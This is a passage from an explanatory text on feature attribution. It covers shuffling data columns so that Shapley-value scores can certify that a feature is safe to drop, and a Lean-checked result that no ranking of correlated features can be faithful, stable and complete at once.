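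They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average also covers these unusual combinations. They prove that if a feature's average score is then small, dropping the feature has little effect on the model's predictions. The guarantee holds for KernelSHAP even if its estimates of the Shapley values are inaccurate. On the XOR example, exact Shapley values would pass this test, because only the noise features score zero. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it uses scores from many inputs to answer a question about the whole function.

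Researchers who use scores to learn about the data face another limit when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a proof checked with Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. If two features are always equal, one training run might produce a model that uses only the first, and another run a model that uses only the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so it changes from run to run. A stable ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The change between runs isn't a defect for an auditor examining one lender's network, because the two networks use different features, but a biologist looking for important genes can't treat either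 ranking as a fact about the genes.
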